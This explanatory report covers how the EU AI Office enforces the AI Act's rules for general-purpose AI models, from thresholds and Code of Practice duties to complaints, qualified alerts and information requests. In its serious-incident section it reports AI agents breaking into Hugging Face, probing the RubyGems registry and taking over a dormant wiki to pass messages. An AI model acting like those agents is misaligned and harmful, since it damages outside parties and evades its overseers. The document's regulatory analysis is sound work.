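# The EU AI Office's enforcement steps for general-purpose AI models, from information request to withdrawal

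## Who is supervised, by whom, and with which powers

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages. Most of them cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications, and national authorities enforce most of those rules. Chapter V covers the models inside such products, including OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The original 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it later, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

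Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce Chapter V, and it does so through its department, the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies behind general-purpose AI models, examine the models, require the companies to reduce risks, fine them and, as its strongest measure, require them to withdraw a model from the European market.

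### The models and the companies behind them

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The definition, reproduced on the *Article 51* page of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's reference site on the Act, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

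The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) add a numerical threshold to that definition, which has none. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computation, so the threshold is low by current standards. Because the threshold is only indicative, a model above it may fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and a model below it may fall within the definition.

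The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. "Placing on the market" includes offering the model as a download, through a cloud service or programming interface, or built into an app. The Commission interprets this to include internal use if the model runs a process that is essential to a service for outsiders or that affects people's rights in the EU. A firm that adapts another company's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and it then has to document only its own changes.

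It is less settled whether Chapter V applies to a developer that sells its model only outside the EU when a customer builds the model into a product that reaches Europe. The Future of Life Institute, in its overview of the enforcement rules, argues that it could, but concedes that practice has yet to confirm this. The Commission's guidelines allow a developer to state unequivocally that its model may not go on the EU market. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* that the guidelines do not explain how to make such a statement, and saw a possible opportunity for companies that want to release some models region by region.

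### Systemic-risk models

Providers of a smaller group of models, those with systemic risk, have heavier duties. Under the Act, systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

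A general-purpose model can be classified as a model with systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training computation exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model. The second is by designation, in which the Commission uses criteria in an annex to the Act to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It may do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still included both routes and the 10^25 figure.

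Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore fall due during training. In it, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but this does not suspend the extra duties that apply to systemic-risk models. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. A provider whose model was designated on the annex criteria can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also ensure that an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models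 is public.

The threshold of 10^25 operations can catch unremarkable models as computing gets cheaper and miss strong ones as algorithms improve. Designation can bring in a strong model below the threshold, but only one model at a time. An unremarkable model above it can be excluded only if its provider rebuts the classification, and each rebuttal adds to the AI Office's work. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission's fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists the threshold as under review. The Commission must amend it "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which leaves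 the timing largely to its own judgement.

### What providers must do

Articles 53 and 54 apply to providers of all general-purpose models. In plain words, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
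- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out;
- publish a summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template;
- cooperate with the Commission and national authorities;
- if it has no establishment in the EU, appoint a representative there before the model goes on the market.

Providers of free and open-source models need not produce the two sets of documentation or appoint the representative. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, as the European Commission's *Article 53* page states for the documentation.

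Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use (wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

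Much of what providers must do depends on terms like "state of the art" and "adequate", and they cannot learn from the Act alone which tests to run or how much mitigation is enough.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the 2025 Code of Practice to fill that gap, and the Commission and the member states then confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security covers only providers of systemic-risk models.

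Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Meta declined, as the trade outlet PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must demonstrate another adequate way of meeting them, and the Commission then assesses whether it has.

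Signing the Code gives a provider limited legal protection, because under the Act only a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a presumption of compliance. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to the Code instead. Signatories do get narrower supervision. In guidelines that the Future of Life Institute quotes, the Commission undertakes to "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code" and mentions increased trust as a further benefit. The institute reasonably concludes that outsiders who notice trouble will matter more if the regulator is mostly checking signatories against the Code.

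### Who does what

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). In practice, the AI Office monitors, talks to companies and examines models, while the Commission makes the formal decisions. The lawmakers' stated reason for centralising these powers was to make the best use of expertise at EU level (European Commission, *Recital 162*).

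A national market surveillance authority, which checks AI products already on sale, cannot itself act against a model provider under Chapter V, but it can ask the Commission to do so where its own work requires it. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament, describes the Board's tasks as advisory and coordinating. The Commission selects the scientific panel's experts for their technical knowledge. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it qualified alerts, but it cannot give orders to a provider either.

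Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the AI Office. Days before its powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. That figure excludes the rest of the AI Office, but it is still small given the tens of models that may soon exceed the threshold.

### When the rules began to apply

Providers have had to meet the duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not use its enforcement powers or impose fines. The AI Office also promised that, during that year only, it would not treat companies that had signed the Code as in breach if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. It would instead assume good faith and work with them. The Commission says it enforces all the duties in full from 2 August 2026, with fines if necessary.

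Article 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives providers extra time, until 2 August 2027, to make models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act. This extension probably matters less for frontier models than for others, because the leading companies have replaced their flagship models several times since August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect six days before the powers began. It is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, but it also expanded the AI Office's oversight of AI systems, rather than of models. The office now has sole oversight of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines.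 CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. For the systems it oversees, the office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including on-site inspections and periodic penalties.

The Omnibus seems to have left the powers over models unchanged. Its preamble treats the Commission's exclusive competence over models as already settled by Article 88, and the consolidated text marks no amendment in Article 93, which contains the strongest measures. The AI Office can therefore now supervise a company that runs a chatbot on its own model in two capacities, with different powers in each. The steps that follow involve only the powers over the model.

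### The steps, and the order in which the Commission means to use them

The July 2025 guidelines promise a "collaborative, staged and proportionate approach" to supervision, as quoted by PPC Land. According to Paul, Weiss, the guidelines encourage providers to approach the AI Office early to receive this treatment. A year later, the European Commission said its "first tool of choice" was "technical compliance dialogues", the informal talks that the AI Office had been holding with providers since 2025. The Commission expected to intensify these talks after 2 August 2026 and reserved formal powers for cases where talks were not enough.

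Commentators often rank those powers by severity and call the result an escalation ladder. The steps are these:

| Step | Article of the AI Act | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue (informal) | none | AI Office |
| Structured dialogue (formal but optional) | 91, 92 and 93 | AI Office |
| Information request | 91 | Commission |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | AI Office |
| Request to comply with the duties | 93(1)(a) | Commission |
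| Commitments made binding | 93(3) | Commission |
| Request to mitigate a systemic risk | 93(1)(b) | Commission |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93(1)(c) | Commission |
| Fines | 101 | Commission |

The Act does not require the Commission to take every enforcement step in order, though some steps depend on others. For instance, the Commission can require mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to serious concern. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the three kinds of request under a single general condition, that they be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office "may" open a structured dialogue first, but does not have to. Nothing in the article requires milder measures to fail before the Commission can request withdrawal. Starting with milder measures is the Commission's policy, set out in guidelines that are not legally binding.

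## How a concern reaches the AI Office

The AI Office can itself look for possible problems with a model or its provider, and five groups of outsiders can formally alert it.

| Channel | Who can use it | What the AI Office must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The AI Office itself | Nothing fixed |
| Complaint about a model | Companies that build AI systems on another firm's model | Examine it, and tell the complainant if it is ineligible |
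| Request to act | National market surveillance authorities | Nothing fixed |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Keep their identity confidential |
| Serious-incident report | Providers of systemic-risk models, who must report | Nothing fixed |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel, by majority vote | Decide within two weeks whether to act |

None of these signals automatically triggers a formal step against a provider under the AI Act. Someone at the Commission or the AI Office has to decide to take it. US nuclear regulation, by contrast, uses performance indicators with fixed thresholds, and a reactor that crosses one comes under closer supervision. The AI Office also need not wait for a signal. Recital 162 allows it to investigate on its own initiative, so a newspaper article can be enough to prompt an investigation.

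### Monitoring

Under Article 89(1) (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* page), the AI Office "may take the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes of practice. The article sets no inspection schedule or minimum number of checks.

Companies that have signed the Code supply much of the information that may raise a concern about their models. According to the law firm BCLP in *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice*, a signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a systemic-risk model on the market. The report explains how the signatory identified, analysed and reduced the model's systemic risks. The signatory also has a company-wide Framework, which sets out the levels of risk it will accept and the safeguards it needs at each level. Under the Code's *Safety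 & Security Chapter*, a signatory must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

Signatories must keep assessing a model throughout its life. They run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a given amount of training compute, and monitor the model after release. They carry out a full assessment before release and repeat it whenever the Model Report is due for an update. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe its argument that the risks are acceptable no longer holds. It must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

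In principle, the AI Office should hear about a growing risk before it causes an accident, but the provider picks the trigger points and judges whether its own case still holds. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. The AI Office is legally free to verify such claims, because under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

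Staffing is the tighter constraint. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for 100 people in that unit. They also warned that nobody at the office was responsible for following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for its work. That may have improved since, as the office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and automated AI research to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026.

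### Complaints, tip-offs and requests from national authorities

The Act gives downstream providers, companies that build AI systems on another firm's model, the right to complain about that firm. Article 89(2), as reproduced on the legal reference site ai-act-law.eu, requires the complaint to give a contact point for the model's provider, describe the facts, identify the rules at issue and explain why the complainant thinks the provider broke them.

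The Commission published a complaint form for downstream providers two days before its enforcement powers began. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complaint can allege a breach of any duty in Articles 53 to 55, such as missing documentation or poor risk assessment. The complainant must identify itself and show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, and it then gets a reference number. The Commission promises to examine the information confidentially and to tell complainants if their case is ineligible or outside its remit, but it gives no deadline and does not commit to an investigation.

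Complaints have limited confidentiality. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the accused provider can obtain access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies complain, which seems right because a small software firm may depend entirely on the model supplier it would be accusing.

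Others have no equivalent right. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office alone oversees. The tool expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Neither form is meant for a novelist who suspects that a provider ignored her copyright opt-out, though she can write to the AI Office.

The AI Office opened an anonymous whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025 for employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies at AI labs (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can follow the progress of a report and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). At first, the law did not protect them if an employer retaliated because their report had breached a non-disclosure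 agreement, as the Commission warned. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who make such reports, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* noted in advance. The tool matters because staff may know about a problem that their company has decided not to report, or has not reported yet.

A national authority can ask the Commission to act, for instance when the fault in a recruitment tool seems to lie in the underlying model. It can also ask for the scientific panel's help with its own case under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, which sets the panel's rules. The authority must show that the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, taking the panel's workload into account, and must give reasons if it refuses. The panel's help does not open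 a case against the model's provider.

### Serious-incident reports

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay", but gives no number of days. The Code does, and its deadlines for a first report depend on the harm, as set out in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
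- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A provider's first report may omit details it does not yet know. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. To encourage candour, the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. It also expects signatories to keep records before any incident occurs, because the relevant information is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of one.

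It is less clear which incidents providers must report. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

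A cybersecurity breach that causes none of these is not on the list, although the Code sets a deadline for reporting one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count such breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The Commission has also drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*).

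The disagreement affects the best-known case so far, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI reported the break-in, but Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel.

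Unreleased models are a further gap. The duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in chiefly to an internal research model. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, as well as near misses. Near misses seem especially important because an agent that escapes its test environment without doing damage may reveal the same weakness as one that does harm.

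Even a clear reporting duty works only if the provider notices the incident and decides to report it. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed it had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for flaws to exploit.

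Outsiders also discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported this to the EU. Euractiv wrote that it had not. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI reported it but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the report came "without undue delay".

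GovAI found that the public had learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies the agents had breached. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed its breach first, on 16 July, and that OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later. The AI Office may sometimes know more than the public, but it had no monitoring that caught the wiki takeover.

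The reporting duty does not require the Commission to follow up on a report, but the Commission did so in the Hugging Face case. Fischer and Presta recount that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the information requests that the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The qualified alert

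The scientific panel's alert is the most formal of these signals. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The standard is suspicion, so the panel does not have to prove its case. It does have to give reasons. An alert must contain at least:

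- the provider's point of contact;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

Members can start preparing an alert without being asked. To issue it, they need a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The implementing regulation lets the panel's rules of procedure allow voting by silence, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. This could make a majority easier to reach.

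The scientific panel may find evidence harder to get than votes. It cannot demand documents from a provider, but it can ask the Commission to do so. A member appointed as rapporteur for the task has to make the request, and a third of the members, or 20 of 60, have to approve it. The rapporteur has to show that they could not do the work without the information. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see them, so the other members could have to vote on an alert without having read the evidence behind it. The panel can also gather evidence by holding hearings with outside parties, and the conclusions of those hearings are public.

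The AI Office must evaluate each alert and decide within two weeks whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, which range from information requests to withdrawal. This period starts only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first. If it decides to use these powers, it must inform the AI Board beforehand, and three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

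If the AI Office chooses not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. Under Article 90, the European Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so the panel can force a decision but not an investigation. According to the Commission's *Recital 163* page, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", which sounds automatic, but recitals only help to interpret a law.

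No qualified alert had become public by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself, but it mentions no alert. The lack of a public alert is weak evidence that there has been none. The panel's opinions and recommendations must be published, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but the rule does not mention alerts. The AI Office could therefore receive and close an alert without the public finding out.

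## Structured dialogue and information requests

Once a concern reaches the AI Office, the office can discuss it with the provider, or the Commission can send the provider a formal request for information. The provider must answer a formal request. The articles on structured dialogue don't require it to take part in discussions, although refusing every invitation might breach its general duty to cooperate with the Commission.

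### Structured dialogue

The Act lets the AI Office start a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting information (Article 91(2)), access to a model (Article 92(7)) or a measure (Article 93(2)). Each article uses the words "may initiate", so the office can skip the dialogue and the provider has no right to one. None of the three articles sets a format or a time limit.

Structured dialogue is legally separate from the informal technical compliance dialogues, and the difference affects how long the Commission has to impose a fine. It normally has five years from the infringement. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period. Restarts can extend it to ten years, or longer if there is a court case.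 Some informal talks might also restart the period. The regulation does not list them, but it covers "any action" that the Commission takes for its investigation.

The Act does not specify what a dialogue held before an information request should cover. The AI Office could use it to learn which documents a provider has and how long the provider needs to produce them. The Commission could then request less information, or none. The subjects are more specific for a dialogue held before a request for access. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing that risk. Good answers might make access unnecessary, or help the AI Office decide which tests to run itself.

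The structured dialogue can end a case before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers during it to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The reasons for holding a structured dialogue before requesting information are mostly practical. The AI Office has few people for this work, and a provider knows its own records far better than an outsider. An official who asks for "all safety evaluations" may receive thousands of files, when a short conversation could have identified the few that matter.

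Skipping the dialogue makes more sense when harm is already happening or when the office suspects that a company is hiding something, because talks take time and show the provider what the office is looking for. The Commission may also find it harder to penalise a false statement in a dialogue than a false answer to a request. The European Commission's *Article 101* page includes, among the grounds for a fine, failing to comply with an Article 91 request and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The wording on misleading information does not mention Article 91, so it might cover a false statement in a dialogue, but the more natural reading is that it concerns answers to requests.

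Relying on talks alone can also give a provider grounds to object to a later evaluation. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. If the Commission has never sent a request, the provider can object that this condition is not met. The office does not need an earlier request to investigate the systemic risks of a systemic-risk model.

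### What the Commission can ask for

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a Lawfare analysis, calls the information request the foundation of enforcement because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what models can do and how companies trained them.

Under the current text of Article 91, given on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, such as technical documentation and test results. It can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. That might include a log of which employees can copy a model's weights, if the Commission needs it to judge whether the provider's security is adequate.

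As worded, the necessity test applies only to the additional information. A provider can hardly refuse to hand over documents that the law already requires it to keep. In principle, it can more easily object to an additional question, but it has to argue that the Commission could assess compliance without the answer. That is difficult when the duties use terms such as "adequate", because many facts could bear on whether a safeguard is adequate. The Commission would find it much harder to justify a question about the price of a future product.

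Under Article 91, the Commission can request information without suspecting an infringement, so it can question many companies at once. It also does not have to open fine proceedings first. However, the article lets it demand answers only from the provider of the model concerned, not from other companies such as a cloud company that hosts the model, an outside firm that tested it or a customer that noticed problems with it.

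A request must state:

- its legal basis;
- its purpose;
- the information required;
- the period for answering;
- the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The purpose matters most if the provider objects, because it gives both sides something against which to judge whether a question is necessary.

Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum period for an answer. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to set a deadline that takes account of all the interests concerned, including the right to be heard and the need to avoid delaying the investigation. The period starts on the next working day. A provider can ask for more time before the deadline, giving reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are sufficient and whether the delay would harm the investigation.

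The provider or its EU representative must supply the requested information. If the provider is a company, the people whom the law or the company's statutes authorise to represent it must do so. Authorised lawyers can answer on a client's behalf, but the client remains fully responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

Answers are normally submitted digitally and need a qualified electronic signature, which EU law regulates. The implementing regulation also covers information that a provider shares in real or near-real time, for example through a programming interface. The Commission decides how and for how long the provider shares this information, and may first invite the provider to suggest another method. This seems to allow a continuing feed of data, such as figures from a provider's monitoring system, as well as a single set of documents.

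A different test applies to requests made on the scientific panel's behalf. Access to the information must be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks. Those tasks include warning of possible systemic risks, so a request could concern a model whose provider appears to comply with every duty. Providers have the same duty to answer these requests as any others.

### The first round

The Commission used its new power within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that, according to a spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.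 The questions concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models.

Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which includes an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, describes two sets of questions in the round. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and some developers of the "most advanced" models received questions about security and safety. The accounts are compatible if the smaller group was among the 30 or so companies. That would also fit Mätzler's report that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

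On security, Virkkunen said the Commission asked companies how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission could see without a request that a summary was missing, but a request makes the question formal and gives the company a deadline.

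Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the security request had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them in recent months. This matches the Commission's stated policy of talking first. However, the Commission may get fewer formal answers from the companies it talks to most, which could include some of the largest developers.

The round of information requests came shortly after several security incidents at AI companies. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the two and quoted Virkkunen as ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. But the round was broader than the later requests about incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews covered in October. Mätzler infers from the round that the AI Office now expects providers to have finished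 preparations such as classifying their models and drafting the documentation.

### Can the Commission fine a provider for silence?

The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. That phrase has a precise meaning in EU competition law. Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for competition cases, allows the Commission to seek information "by simple request or by decision" (text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Requests for information*).

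Bird & Bird's *Avoiding risks when responding to competition authority information requests* distinguishes simple requests from requests by decision. The Commission's competition department sends simple requests, which companies may choose not to answer, but the Commission can fine those that give incorrect or misleading answers. The full body of commissioners adopts requests by decision, which companies must answer completely and truthfully. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Call my bluff* (2015) says a company is entitled to throw a simple request "into the shredder".

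| | Competition law: simple request | Competition law: request by decision | AI Act: Article 91 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for not answering? | No | Yes | Yes, on the wording of Article 101 |
| Fine for an incomplete answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for an incorrect or misleading answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act does not distinguish between a simple request and a decision. Article 91 provides only for a "request", and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently "failed to comply" with the request. The omission looks deliberate, because EU lawmakers had included the distinction in the Digital Markets Act, the 2022 law that regulates the largest online platforms. Better Regulation's *Article 21 Requests for information* shows that the Commission can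 ask for information in either way under that law. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that information requests would become "mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe.

A provider that ignored an August request would still have two arguments. First, a company familiar with competition law could infer from the title that answering was voluntary, which might count against a finding of negligence. Second, Article 91 requires the request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not of a fine for failing to answer, whereas Article 92 requires a request for access to warn of the fine for refusing it.

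These arguments seem weaker than the plain wording of Articles 91 and 101. The missing warning does not remove the duty to answer, and a company with lawyers could easily check whether the AI Act has a voluntary kind of request. The Commission can probably fine a provider for ignoring even a "simple" request, though the EU courts would ultimately decide.

In practice, the Commission may give a company that ignores an information request a second chance. Euractiv describes a procedure in which the Commission sends a new request, and the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one. This resembles the sequence in competition cases and would make a fine easier to defend in court. It would also give an uncooperative company extra time, which matters because a developer may release several models in a year.

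### How a request can go wrong

A missing answer is the easiest failure to detect, but whether an answer is late can be less clear. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, a digital document counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. A provider that files an hour before the deadline therefore depends on the Commission to acknowledge the filing promptly.

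Even if an answer arrives on time, the regulation treats it as not received when the file is unusable or contains malware, or when the Commission cannot verify the signature. The Commission must tell the sender without undue delay and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. This protects companies from losing a case over a corrupted file, but a company could also use it to stall for a few days.

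Providers and the Commission are likely to disagree over secrecy, especially about security. A description of how a company protects its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them, so a provider has security as well as commercial reasons to send as little as it can. It may black out passages or ask the Commission to inspect material without keeping a copy. Article 91 contains no exception for trade secrets. A provider can argue about who else may see a document, but it has no obvious right to withhold it from the Commission just because it contains trade secrets.

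If the Commission opens fine proceedings, it can require a company to identify the secrets in each document, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission can treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim and intends to disclose the information, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

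Partial answers are harder to detect, as a competition case against Eurofield shows. White & Case's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request* reports that the Commission sent Eurofield a simple request in June 2023. After comparing the reply with evidence from dawn raids, which are unannounced searches of business premises, the Commission suspected it was incomplete and sent a request by decision in October 2023. The second reply was also incomplete, and the Commission opened a separate procedural investigation in November 2024, according to HSF Kramer's *EC first fine for incomplete reply to request for information* (2025). Eurofield and its parent company, Unanime Sport, then admitted liability and supplied the missing information, but the Commission still imposed a fine.

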